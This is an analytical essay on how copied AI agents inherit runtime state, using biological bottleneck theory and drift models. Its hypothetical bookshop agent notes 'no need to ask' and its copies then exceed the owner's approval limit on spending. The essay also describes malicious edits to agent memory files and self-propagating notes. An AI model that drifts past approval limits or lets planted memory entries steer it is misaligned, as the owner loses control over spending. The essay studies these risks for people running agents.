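# Reproductive bottlenecks in copied AI agents: restarting from weights versus inheriting runtime state

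## What a copied agent inherits, and what a bottleneck is

In biology, a reproductive bottleneck is a stage in the life cycle when an organism is reduced to something very small, often a single cell, from which the next generation grows. Whatever a parent passes on has to fit through that stage. AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools and some independence, have offspring too, in the sense that anyone with the right files can copy them. A copy may start with only the trained model and a page of instructions, or it may also inherit everything its parent accumulated while running, including conversation history, notes, passwords and unfinished work.

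For a single copy, the choice between restarting from weights and inheriting runtime state is mostly an engineering detail. Over many rounds of copying, it may determine whether an agent's useful tricks and bad habits reach its descendants, and whether a large population of copies can evolve in anything like the way bacteria do. Biologists have long debated bottlenecks and run experiments on them. Nobody seems to have published the direct test for agents, which would follow both kinds of copy over many generations under selection, so the evidence comes from theory, studies of organisms, and language-model experiments built for other purposes.

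### The parts of an agent

A language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. When the model runs, it reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces more tokens, without changing the weights. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats memory as what turns a "stateless text generator" into an agent that adapts.

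*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, defines an autonomous agent as software in which a language model acts as the controller, keeps state from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans towards a user's goal, calls outside tools, and acts without a person approving each step. Its main case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name. OpenClaw is a useful example because its parts are stored in separate files that anyone can open.

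OpenClaw contains every part of the agent except the weights. It connects to a commercial model over the network or to a model on the user's own machine, and the user can swap one for another. Copying an OpenClaw agent that uses a commercial model therefore copies no weights, and the offspring inherits them only in the sense that it calls the same service. The agent's tools run commands, change files and send web requests. Its context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including recent exchanges. The context is temporary and has a maximum length. Two plain-text files persist beyond it. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality and rules of conduct, and MEMORY.md stores accumulated knowledge. The program loads both into the context at startup. A settings file holds the agent's credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, unencrypted. The working files are the scripts,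 spreadsheets and drafts the agent has produced.

The seed prompt is the short text of instructions and identity with which a new agent starts. Runtime state is everything the agent has accumulated since, including context, memory files, tools it has added, credentials and working files. In practice, the two can overlap. SOUL.md begins as a seed prompt, but it is an ordinary file that can be altered. Li and colleagues point out that anyone who alters SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, for instance through a malicious add-on, persistently changes the agent's behaviour.

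Researchers on agent memory instead classify it by physical form. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory held as tokens, memory held in the model's parameters, and latent memory. *MemDefrag* (2026) describes latent memory as information that the model's internal representations carry implicitly. The usual example is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for every new token. The cache is the largest part of an agent's runtime state but matters least for inheritance.

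### Three ways of copying one agent

A hypothetical bookshop runs an agent that orders stock. Its seed prompt, about 500 tokens, tells it to keep the shelves filled within a monthly budget and to ask the owner before placing any order above £500. After three months, its history runs to 100,000 tokens. One of its notes, which has saved the shop some money, records that a certain wholesaler's invoices count delivery twice. Another, from the week before Christmas, when the owner approved eleven large orders in a row, reads "owner happy with large orders, no need to ask." The agent also has a login for the wholesaler's site, a script for reading invoices and a half-completed order.

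The owner then opens a second shop and wants a second agent. She can make a fresh start by launching the same model with the same 500 tokens. The new agent overpays the wholesaler until it finds the invoice error, and it asks before large orders. Or she can make a full-state copy, which duplicates everything. That agent checks invoices correctly from its first day, spends £2,000 without asking, and may well complete the half-filled order while the original is completing it too. A partial handover falls between the two. The copy receives a selection or summary of the parent's state, such as a page of notes on how to deal with the suppliers.

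What a partial handover passes on depends heavily on who does the selecting. The owner would strike out the line about large orders. If the agent writes the summary, the line may well survive, because nothing in the notes marks it as a mistake. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested what models select. Hao and Ho first fine-tuned five open models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. They then asked the models to choose three of five things to include in a second deployment: the exact parameter values, the accumulated context (conversation history and stored memory), an archive of earlier versions, the long-term objective, and the stable preferences. Models trained to identify with their weights chose the weights 54 percentage points more often than versions without this fine-tuning. Models trained to identify with the running process and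 its live context chose the context 32 points more often. The models only chose among labelled options in a single message and did not build anything. Still, the results suggest that an agent left to decide what its successor receives will favor some items over others, and that its training can shift which ones.

The launch procedure alone does not determine what a copy inherits. If the agents in both shops read and write one shared folder, a copy started fresh can read the Christmas note on its first morning. A strictly fresh start requires that the copy have no way to reach the parent's state.

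### What evolution needs

Biologists have stated the conditions for evolution by natural selection without mentioning genes, so we can ask whether AI agents meet them. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. Lewontin held that these conditions predict change at all levels of biological organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection* also gives his 1978 version, which requires offspring to inherit the variation itself rather than reproductive success. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains that this is enough because, if tall parents have more offspring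 and height runs in families, the next generation is taller even if height no longer affects anyone's success.

For agents, the most useful point in that paper is that inheritance only requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation. The resemblance need not reach any fixed level.

Suppose a hundred bookshops run agents from the same weights and the same seed prompt. After three months the agents differ, since each has its own notes, and some have done so well that their owners want more of them. Every owner makes fresh starts. Each new agent is then an almost perfect match for what its parent was on its first day, and an equally perfect match for what the other ninety-nine were on theirs. The copying is about as faithful as copying can be, and there is no heritable variation in it whatever. An owner who picks the best agent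 in the country as the parent gets the same offspring as an owner who picks the worst. With full-state copies, the offspring of the best agent carry the best agent's notes, and selection has something to work on. (If some shops use a different seed prompt or a different model, that difference does pass down even through fresh starts, so selection can still act among prompts and among models.)

The biologist John Endler added the condition that the relationship between parents and offspring must be at least partly independent of common environmental effects. An agent restarted from weights and put to work in the same shop, for the same owner, may write its own note about large orders by its first Christmas. The shared habit can look inherited, but this is recurrence, because the shop and the shared weights produced the habit separately in parent and offspring.

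Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, as people usually think mutations are, and he allows variation that leans towards improvement. An agent that deliberately rewrites its notes to do better is therefore not disqualified. Nor does it matter that people often choose which agent to copy, since he sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection. He does require reproduction. If owners shut down bad agents but never copy good ones, they are only culling, which is one part of the process.

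The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In one of his examples, two types of organism both reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every two days. Individuals of both types leave two offspring, but the faster type multiplies by 2 per day and the slower by about 1.4. A full-state copy that can start work at once might therefore multiply faster than a fresh start that needs three weeks to learn the job, even if both eventually leave the same number of copies.

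The conditions also have to occur together in the same individuals. Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that some parents may have many offspring that do not especially resemble them, while others have few offspring that resemble them closely. The population then has variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but it need not change. This could easily happen among agents. The owners of the most successful agents might expand by starting new ones from the weights because that is tidier, while the owners of middling agents clone theirs with all their runtime state. The habits of the successful agents would then not be passed on.

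### The narrowing between generations

A bottleneck is a stage at which a life cycle narrows to a single cell. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in the chapter *Individuals*, uses bottlenecks to distinguish reproduction from growth. When a strawberry plant sends out a runner and a new plant roots at the end of it, it is unclear whether the strawberry has reproduced or only grown. One way to decide is to look for a bottleneck and count whatever lies beyond it as a new individual. Humans are a clear case, because all of the around ten trillion cells in a human body derive from one fertilised egg.

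Because growth restarts from one cell after a bottleneck, a small mutation in that cell can alter much of what develops later. The bottleneck also makes the cells of a body start out genetically alike, but mutations accumulate as they divide. A rough calculation by Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives about 1.8 new point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA) per human cell division, so two cells whose common ancestor lies forty divisions back would differ at about 144 places. Every long-lived body is therefore slightly mixed genetically by the end of its life, but its children do not inherit the mixture because each starts from one cell.

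Bottlenecks vary in width. A strawberry runner is more than one cell wide but much narrower than the plant that grows from it, and Godfrey-Smith calls the result a partial fresh start. Cuttings are at the wide end, and one of his examples illustrates the difference between a full-state copy, which is like a cutting, and a fresh start, which is like a seed. Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, differs from its close relative Pinot noir by a mutation in just one of the three cell layers at the growing tip of the shoot. Pollen and ovules come from a different layer, so the grape's seeds would not carry the mutation. But growers propagate the plant by cuttings, which include all three layers, so the mixture has come down intact, most likely from medieval France.

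It is debatable whether the idea carries over to software, partly because of a distinction Godfrey-Smith himself makes. He sorts reproducers into those that use their own machinery, such as cells; collectives whose parts also reproduce, such as animals; and those that depend on outside machinery, such as viruses and genes. He lists three marks of reproduction in collectives: the bottleneck, a separate reproductive line and overall integration. The last two bear on where one agent ends and the next begins. He remarks that the three marks do not seem to help with the other categories, and an agent is much closer to a virus than to an animal because it needs an operating system to copy its files and a computer to run them.

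The claim that copied agents reproduce at all is easier to defend. When a retrovirus infects a cell, the cell makes new virus particles that take their form from the parent but contain none of its matter. The philosopher Jim Griesemer requires material overlap between parent and offspring, which would rule out copied files along with retroviruses. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses plainly evolve, so the requirement is too narrow. Daniel Dennett pressed him further in an exchange published in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book. Dennett imagined a couple who have their genomes sequenced, let a computer shuffle the two sequences as egg and sperm would, and have a laboratory build the resulting DNA, perhaps after the data has travelled by satellite. Both philosophers agreed that the child would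 be theirs. Dennett concluded that inheritance is at bottom a transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith would say only that a structure in the parents reappears in the child. Copied agents count as offspring on either view.

An agent reproduces, but it is hardly a body of cells, so "bottleneck" applies to it by extension. A bottleneck matters for agents for the same reasons it matters for organisms, because it limits what gets through and makes everything later grow from a small beginning. One altered line in a 500-token seed prompt can affect everything the copy goes on to do.

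### Few founders or little information

Biologists usually measure the width of a bottleneck by counting founders, the cells or sometimes individuals from which the next generation grows. A human grows from one cell, and a strawberry runner grows from many. This count doesn't help with agents, because a fresh start and a full-state copy each descend from one parent. Both would count as the narrowest possible bottleneck, although a fresh start inherits nothing the parent acquired and a full-state copy inherits all of it.

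Counting the cells that pass through a bottleneck works in biology because cells carry their differences inside them. If a body is a mixture of a thousand slightly different cells and only one gets through, only one variant gets through. An agent keeps its acquired differences in text, and a single file can hold any number of them. It sometimes helps to count each note in the memory file as a founder. If the file has four hundred notes, a fresh start passes none, a partial handover perhaps ten, and a full-state copy all of them. But notes differ from cells in that one note can cancel another, and a summary can combine ten notes into a sentence.

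For agents, information is a better measure of bottleneck width than the number of founders. Width here means how much of what a parent has acquired can reach its offspring, regardless of file size. Biologists and philosophers of biology would find this somewhat familiar. Burian (2010), reviewing *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes the book's parameter for narrowing as covering "genetic or variational bottlenecks". The two measures also differ for the human egg. A fertilised egg is a single cell, the narrowest possible bottleneck by founder count, yet it contains about six billion DNA bases, or some 1.5 GB at two bits per base. Nearly all of that is common to the whole species, so it doesn't help distinguish one family's line from another's.

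Measured this way, width depends on who wrote the text. A 500-token seed prompt that the developer writes once and reuses for every copy has a width of zero, because it can't contain anything from a particular parent. The same is true of a 50,000-token staff manual reused unchanged. But if each parent writes a 500-token seed prompt for its own offspring, that prompt can carry up to 500 tokens' worth of what the parent acquired.

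### The sizes of the parts

File size and width can differ greatly. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama-3-70B, stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so its weights take up 140 GB, the figure Singh (2026) gives in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify one, since 2 to the power 17 is 131,072. The bookshop agent's history of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 1.7 million bits, or about 0.2 MB, and its seed prompt of 500 tokens takes 8,500 bits, or about 1 KB.

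The cache needs a formula. For every token it processes, the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, in each of several attention heads (the components that relate one token to the others) in each of its layers:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number × tokens

With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 dimensions and 2 bytes per number, this gives 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 GB for 100,000 tokens. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives a similar figure, roughly 40 GiB for 128K tokens.

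| Part of the agent | Size | Specific to this parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | No, if unchanged |
| Attention cache for the history | 33 GB | Yes, but the text and the weights suffice to rebuild it |
| History as text, 100,000 tokens | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Seed prompt, 500 tokens | 1 KB | Only if the parent wrote or altered it |

The cache is about 150,000 times the size of the text behind it, but the text and the weights determine everything in it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which builds the cache. A copy given the 0.2 MB of text can therefore produce its own 33 GB cache. The size of a cache mostly reflects the model's design, not how much the agent has learned. On Singh's figures per token, a history of 100,000 tokens would take about 7 GB in DeepSeek-V2,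 which stores the keys and values in compressed form, and about 52 GB in the larger Llama-3.1-405B.

Rebuilding the cache requires the complete text, including what the tools returned and any reasoning the model wrote for itself. Some systems save space by discarding cache entries for tokens that they predict will not matter again, and Singh points out that this loss is irreversible. A parent running on such a system can no longer use parts of its past that remain in the saved text, so a copy rebuilt from that text would start with more of the parent's history than the parent still had. If parent and copy run on the same server, the serving software does not need to rebuild the cache. It can let several runs share one stored cache and duplicate a block only when one of them writes something different. A full-state copy then uses almost no extra memory at the moment of copying.

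The entry for the weights is true only with the condition "if unchanged". The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists edits to the weights, and adapters (small sets of extra trained numbers that attach to a model), as forms of memory alongside context and files. An agent that retrains itself on its own experience stores part of what it has learned in the 140 GB weights file. A copy launched from that file with a short seed prompt would look like a fresh start but would still inherit the experience, and the bookshop's owner would have no line of text to delete. A fresh start therefore has to use the weights as they were before the parent changed them.

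The measure also fails for credentials, but for a different reason. A login is a few dozen bytes and has no effect on how an agent tends to behave, but it can determine whether a copy is able to place orders, pay for things or rent a computer, and therefore how many copies it leaves.

If the weights don't change, a hundred lineages can each copy the same 140 GB between machines, and none of that data distinguishes one lineage from another. Lineages differ only in their text and the few small files that go with it. The text of one agent's history is about 0.2 MB, roughly a 660,000th the size of the weights, and the part that distinguishes the lineage is smaller because the same model would have written much of the history anyway in the same situation. The things worth inheriting, or worth keeping out, can be much smaller than that. The bookshop agent's note not to bother asking about large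 orders is about ten tokens long, or some twenty bytes, and would fit into the 1 KB seed prompt dozens of times.

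## Mathematical models of bottleneck width

The number of bytes a copy receives is a poor predictor of how its descendants will behave, because a ten-token note can change how much an agent spends. The fraction of a changed habit that survives each round of copying is a better predictor. A one-equation model illustrates why this fraction matters so much, though nobody has fitted the model to real agents.

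### One habit over many generations

Take a habit that an owner can measure, such as the order size above which the bookshop agent asks for permission. The seed prompt sets it at £500. Let x be the distance the habit has moved by the time the agent makes its copy, so an agent that now asks only above £700 has an x of £200. The copy receives a fraction b of this shift. During its own working life it drifts further, by an average amount μ plus random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²:

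x(next) = b·x + μ + noise

A fresh start has b = 0 and a full-state copy has b = 1. Partial handovers mostly fall in between, though b can differ from one habit to another within the same copy. For example, if a page of notes mentions the wholesaler's double-counted delivery but omits the line about large orders, b is close to 1 for the invoice trick and 0 for the spending.

Animal breeders work with a similar quantity. Some of the chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes are active pass from parent to offspring, while others are erased. *A Bayesian Model for the Analysis of Transgenerational Epigenetic Variation* estimates the rate of erasure, called the reset coefficient. *Transgenerational epigenetic heritability for growth, body composition, and reproductive traits in Landrace*, a study of pigs, defines transmissibility as one minus that coefficient. Pig breeders halve it because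 a piglet has two parents, but a copied agent has only one, so its transmissibility is b.

If the average drift settles at some value m, then m has to reproduce itself from one generation to the next. The noise averages out, which leaves m = b·m + μ, and so

m = μ/(1 − b)

The spread between lineages settles in the same way. Multiplying a quantity by b multiplies its variance by b², and each generation's noise is independent of what came before, so V = b²·V + σ² and

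V = σ²/(1 − b²)

Neither equation has a solution at b = 1, because with full-state copies the average rises by μ and the variance by σ² every generation, without limit.

A one-off shift fades over generations, unlike steady drift. Suppose one busy Christmas moves an agent's threshold by an extra £1,000. If each generation inherits a fraction b of the previous generation's shift, a fraction bⁿ remains after n generations. After five generations, about £31 remains if b is 0.5, and about £590 if b is 0.9.

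Selection occurs when owners copy some agents and not others. Let S be the difference between the average x of the agents they copy and the average x of all agents. Selection then changes the next generation's average by b·S from what it would otherwise have been. This relationship has the same form as the breeder's equation, R = h²·S, where R is the response to selection and h² is the heritability of the trait. *Nascent life cycles and the emergence of higher-level individuality* (Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right heritability for asexual organisms is broad-sense heritability, H², the share of all variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of any sort. In the illustrative model, b takes the place of H². But a clone keeps its parent's genes, so a breeder's gains remain after selection stops, while a habit with b below 1 moves back towards m.

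| b | Long-run mean drift | Long-run variance | One-off shift left after five generations | Response to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh start) | μ | σ² | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2μ | 1.33σ² | 3% | 0.5·S |
| 0.9 | 10μ | 5.26σ² | 59% | 0.9·S |
| 1 (full-state copy) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 100% | S |

If the threshold above which an agent asks first rises by an average of £200 over each working life, agents that restart from the weights each end with a threshold of £700. If each agent inherits half of its predecessor's accumulated drift, the final threshold levels off at £900 over successive agents. If it inherits nine tenths, the threshold levels off at £2,500. With full-state copies, the threshold reaches £2,500 by the end of the tenth agent's working life and keeps rising.

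Differences in long-run behaviour can take a long time to appear. After five agents, the nine-tenths lineage stands at about £1,320 and the full-state lineage at £1,500. An owner who had watched only those five would find it hard to tell which kind of copying was in use, although the nine-tenths lineage will level off and the full-state lineage won't.

Among other simplifications, the equation assumes that an agent drifts at the same rate whatever it has inherited. But a copy that reads "no need to ask" may go on to write bolder notes of its own. That would push b above 1, and drift would then compound. At b = 1.1, the tenth agent has drifted by about 16μ, compared with 10μ under exact inheritance. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models amplify an inherited history in this way.

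### Reset, purging and recurrence

If a new agent asks before large orders and its parent did not, its owner might credit the bottleneck or the choice of parent. The model separates these effects. Reset is the part of the parent's drift, (1 − b)·x, that the copy does not inherit. It happens to every copy, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and it removes the invoice trick as well as the overspending. Purging by selection works through S and requires agents that differ, owners who copy the better ones, and a b above zero.

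Selection can remove much of the drift that a reset would remove. Suppose μ and σ are equal, drift is roughly normally distributed, and in each generation owners copy only the half of the agents that have drifted least. The long-run mean drift is then about 1.5μ at b = 0.9, compared with 10μ without selection, and about 1.2μ at b = 0.5, compared with 2μ. With full-state copies, the mean almost stops rising. Fresh starts stay at μ whichever agents the owners choose. Much of the case for narrow copying therefore depends on how well owners can judge drift when they choose agents. If the drift is in a habit that appears only at Christmas and owners choose in June, S is zero and the figures without selection apply.

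The μ in the equation represents recurrence. A narrow bottleneck doesn't change μ, so even an agent that starts fresh will have drifted by μ by the end of its working life. Restarting more often reduces this drift by giving each agent less time to drift. The other remedies are to change the seed prompt, the weights or the conditions in the shop.

### When copies resemble their parents anyway

The three processes are easy to confuse in practice because an observer usually sees only that a copy behaves like its parent. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) shares with Godfrey-Smith the standard of checking whether copies resemble their parents more than they resemble other agents. This check can distinguish the processes only if the shops are alike.

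Shops usually differ, though. Some owners approve everything and others query every invoice, and a copy often works in the same shop as its parent. Suppose that every copy starts fresh in its parent's shop, and that differences between shops contribute as much variance to drift as random noise does. A plot of each copy's drift against its parent's will then have a slope of 0.5, the same as if all shops were identical and each copy inherited half its parent's drift. The copies resemble their parents more than they resemble other agents, but only because they work in the same shops.

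*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in a model of groups containing competing particles of two colours. Under some rules of competition, the colours approach a fixed balance, and they can reach it within one group's lifetime if that lifetime is long and many particles found the group. Offspring groups then match their parents' colour because every group ends up with the same balance.

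Breeders separate the two explanations by cross-fostering. They give newborn animals to unrelated mothers and see whether the young take after their birth mother or the one that raised them. According to the review *Intergenerational Transmission of Characters Through Genetics, Epigenetics, Microbiota, and Learning in Livestock*, such experiments have shown that maternal care directly affects how offspring respond to stress.

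The same test would work on agents. For example, agent A might have drifted by £600 in a lenient shop, and agent B by £100 in a strict one. An experimenter could copy both and put some copies of each in the other's shop. The table gives the expected average drift in two cases. In the first, copies inherit half of their parent's drift, and the lenient and strict shops add £300 and £50. In the second, copies inherit none of it, and the shops add £600 and £100.

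| Copy of | Works in the shop of | Half inherited | Nothing inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | £600 | £600 |
| B | B | £100 | £100 |
| A | B | £350 | £100 |
| B | A | £350 | £600 |

Copies that stay in their home shop give the same results in both cases, however many there are, so only swapped copies can distinguish the cases. To estimate b, the experimenter compares copies of A with copies of B in the same shop and divides the gap by the gap between the parents. In the strict shop, the estimate is £250 / £500, or 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of £200, the £250 gap would be nearly three standard errors from zero with ten copies of each agent in that shop.

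Agents are easier to test than piglets because an experimenter can make any number of duplicates and transplant a single file. But the shop must contain nothing left over from the parent's work. If agent A has saved notes in a shared folder or persuaded the wholesaler to raise the account's credit limit, an unrelated agent working there will pick up some of A's drift, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute it to the shop. Starting fresh agents in shops where neither parent has worked, with owners matched for strictness, would show how large this error is.

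### How many items get through

So far the model has treated inheritance as a fraction of a single number, but memory consists of separate entries, and the number passed on also matters. Suppose each entry independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption at each copying. This represents errors such as summarising mistakes or malicious edits, because an exact file copy introduces none. The probability that all n entries arrive uncorrupted is then 0.99 to the power n, which is 82 per cent for 20 entries and 0.7 per cent for 500.

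The expected share of bad entries is 1 per cent for both copy sizes, but the bad entries are spread differently across copies. About eighty-two of every hundred 20-entry copies have none, and most of the rest have one. Nearly all 500-entry copies have some, typically around five. An owner who can check copies before putting them to work would need to make 1.2 small copies on average to get a clean one, compared with about 150 large ones. Selection therefore has almost no clean lineages to favour when copies are large.

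The drawback of the small handover is that it drops 480 entries, most of them sound. The argument also assumes that one bad entry is enough to spoil a copy, which is plausible for an entry such as "no need to ask" but much less so for a misspelt supplier's name.

### Moving variation from inside groups to between them

*The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction* (Ryan, 2016) treats the cells that found a new group as a sample from the parent group. With n founders, the expected variation within the new group is (n − 1)/n of the variation within the parent, and the remaining 1/n becomes variation between offspring groups. The share that becomes variation between groups is therefore all of it with one founder, half with two and a twentieth with twenty.

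The formula does not depend on the size of the parent, so twenty founders have the same effect whether they come from four hundred cells or forty thousand. By this reasoning, a handover of twenty notes is just as narrow for an agent with a large memory as for one with a small memory, at least for this purpose.

The effect is largest when variants are evenly mixed. A bottleneck usually loses a rare variant. If one note in 400 is harmful, a copy that inherits 20 notes at random has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. In the other 5 per cent of copies, the harmful note's share rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Selection can act on this difference between copies.

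Ratcliff and colleagues list three effects of groups being uniform inside and different from one another. Evolution within the group stalls because its cells have no heritable differences for selection to act on. Group traits become more heritable because the mix of cells no longer changes between generations. Selection among groups works faster because the groups differ more.

Ryan tested part of this in a simulation with 200 groups of cells playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the others although all would do better by cooperating. Groups reproduced through bottlenecks of fixed size, from 1,024 founders down to one. Cooperation stayed close to zero at wide and moderately narrow bottlenecks, then jumped to a high level around the middle of the logarithmic scale. For a single round with these payoffs, the 1/n rule gives cooperation no net benefit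 with two founders and a net benefit only with one. The jump came at a much wider bottleneck because the effect accumulates when every generation passes through the bottleneck.

An agent's notes also compete for the limited space in a summary. Most useful notes contain no instruction to copy them, but a note that reads "include this line in every handover" would persist in memory whatever its effect on the agent.

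### Three life cycles compared

The founders of a group may come from one parent or from many, and Ratcliff and colleagues show how much this matters. They follow a mutation with two effects. In each round of the life cycle it multiplies its carriers' numbers, relative to other cells, by 1 + s_c. A group consisting entirely of mutants also leaves 1 + s_g times as many offspring as a group with none, and mixed groups fall proportionately in between. The paper compares the mutation's progress in three life cycles:

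- Clumping: cells live singly for a time, then N of them clump together at random.
- Growth from one cell: cells also live singly for a time, but each group grows from one of them.
- Chains: cells never live singly. They grow in chains, which break into shorter chains.

When the mutation benefits both cells and groups, it spreads fastest in groups that grow from one cell. Each of these groups is either all mutant or has no mutants, so each round multiplies the ratio of mutants to non-mutants by (1 + s_c)(1 + s_g).

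Clumping dilutes the group benefit. In random clumps of N cells, a mutant's group has on average one more mutant than a non-mutant's group, because it includes the mutant itself, so its share of mutants is higher by 1/N. The group benefit therefore raises the fitness of the mutation that causes it by only about s_g/N, the same 1/n factor as in Ryan's formula.

A mutation can help the group but harm the cell, for example with s_g = 0.10 and s_c = −0.05. In clumps of five, the mutation gains about 2 per cent from its effect on the group and loses 5 per cent from its effect on the cell, so it dies out. Ratcliff and colleagues did not see such a mutation spread in groups formed by clumping under any conditions they tried. In groups that grow from one cell, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants rises by 4.5 per cent a round, which would take the mutation from 1 per cent of the population to about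 45 per cent in a hundred rounds. If the group benefit only equalled the harm to the cell, the mutation would die out even in these groups.

Mutations of this costly kind spread fastest in the chains, even though a chain never narrows to one cell. In the model, a mutant's descendants sit side by side, so when a chain breaks, at most one of the pieces contains both mutants and non-mutants. Because the two types rarely share a chain, the cost to the cell seldom has an effect. A fragment of many closely related cells can thus act as a single-cell bottleneck does. This is a reason to be wary of judging how narrow a handover is by its length. Twenty notes that all derive from one lesson may be a narrower bottleneck, in terms of relatedness, than three notes from three different agents.

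For agents, the clumping life cycle resembles a shared library to which many agents add notes and from which each new agent draws a few. If a note makes its agent more reliable but is no more likely to be chosen, it shares credit for the agent's success with the other notes drawn. A note that is more likely to be chosen can spread without making its agent more reliable. If the model applies to agents, useful but inconspicuous habits are less likely to persist in pooled memories than in a single line of descent, and inheriting a lot of state from one parent may be safer than inheriting a little from many.

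### When wider bottlenecks reverse the direction of evolution

All the results so far change smoothly with width, apart from the jump in Ryan's simulation. In a model of nested populations, where cells live in patches that themselves reproduce, widening the bottleneck can reverse the direction of evolution. In the setting Bourrat and colleagues describe, cells grow on separate patches of food and die when the food runs out. Occasionally some cells disperse and colonise empty patches, and patches with more living cells at that moment send out more colonists. When dispersal comes long after the food would normally run out, patches of slow-growing cells do better because they still have living cells to send. But within any patch that contains both types, fast growers outcompete slow ones.

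If one cell founds each patch, fast-growing and restrained cells rarely share a patch. New patches therefore resemble their parents, and selection among patches favours restraint. Nitschke, Black and colleagues (2023) varied the number of founders in *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations*. Larger bottlenecks at first only slowed evolution, but beyond a certain size, which depended on how cells behaved within a patch, evolution reversed direction. This is probably because with enough founders most patches contain some fast growers, and competition within patches then outweighs competition between them.

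Nitschke and colleagues also let the bottleneck size fluctuate at random. Narrow bottlenecks counteracted the reversal even when they were very unlikely.

This last result may be the most useful one for people who run copied agents, since it suggests that a few fresh starts among many full-state copies could be enough. The one-equation model also gives some support. If each copy has a one in ten chance of being a fresh start and is otherwise a full-state copy, average drift settles at 10μ, the same as for a steady handover of nine tenths. But the lineages differ far more, because some have just restarted and others have been accumulating drift for thirty generations. With μ equal to σ, the standard deviation is 10μ, against 2.3μ for the steady handover. Owners who copy the better agents therefore have much more variation to choose from, including freshly restarted lineages. Without that selection,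 average drift is no lower than under the steady handover.

### Rebuilding from a small start

Richard Dawkins proposed another advantage of a small start in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism that regrows from one cell can change its whole design with one mutation, whereas one that reproduced by splitting would have to alter a working adult body piece by piece. As *Multicellularity in animals* puts it, development "starts afresh each generation rather than building on a complicated body plan". Ryan mentions the biologist Rick Grosberg's related suggestion that the bottleneck acts as an "epigenetic reset button" and lets a cyclical programme of development begin again.

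Suppose the bookshop's owner wants records filed by supplier instead of by date. If she makes a full-state copy of the agent, she has to convert three months of notes and the invoice script that relies on their old order. If she starts fresh, she changes one line of the seed prompt, and the new agent files everything by supplier from the first day. A bad line would affect the new agent's work just as widely. In the model, a fresh start has b = 0 for what the parent did at work but b = 1 for whatever gets into the seed prompt, which may also alter μ for every later generation.

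The main danger of narrow inheritance is Muller's ratchet, the process by which an asexual population irreversibly accumulates harmful mutations. Lineages occasionally pick up errors, and by bad luck the last error-free lineage may leave no offspring. From then on every lineage has at least one error, and the same thing can happen again with a second. Sexual organisms escape because recombination can rebuild a clean genome from two damaged ones. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* explains that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are especially exposed because they have their own DNA, which usually comes from the mother alone and seldom recombines.

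The ratchet applies to agents only if errors can enter what is passed on, as when each agent rewrites the prompt for its successor. It does not affect a seed prompt that the developer stores once and reuses unchanged. With a 1 per cent chance per generation of an unnoticed harmful error, only 37 per cent of lineages would still have a sound prompt after a hundred generations. An owner who kept a single lineage would have no clean one to go back to if its prompt were corrupted. Developers can escape the ratchet by keeping the original file, which is not possible with mitochondria. Comparing the prompts of two lineages and merging the sound parts would work like recombination.

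Bottlenecks can also slow the ratchet. Bergstrom and Pritchard (1998), in *Germline bottlenecks and the evolutionary maintenance of mitochondrial genomes*, modelled the stage at which only a few mitochondrial genomes pass into the cells that become eggs. In their model, the bottleneck made hosts differ more in fitness, which strengthened selection against harmful mutations and so slowed the ratchet. Edwards, Røyrvik and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding organelle mutational meltdown across eukaryotes with or without a germline bottleneck*, likewise describe the animal bottleneck as a source of variation between cells that lets selection keep mutant DNA rare. Whether a bottleneck helps depends on how many lineages selection can act on. For laboratory populations of a soil bacterium, *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular* suggests that different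 traits may respond differently to bottlenecks.

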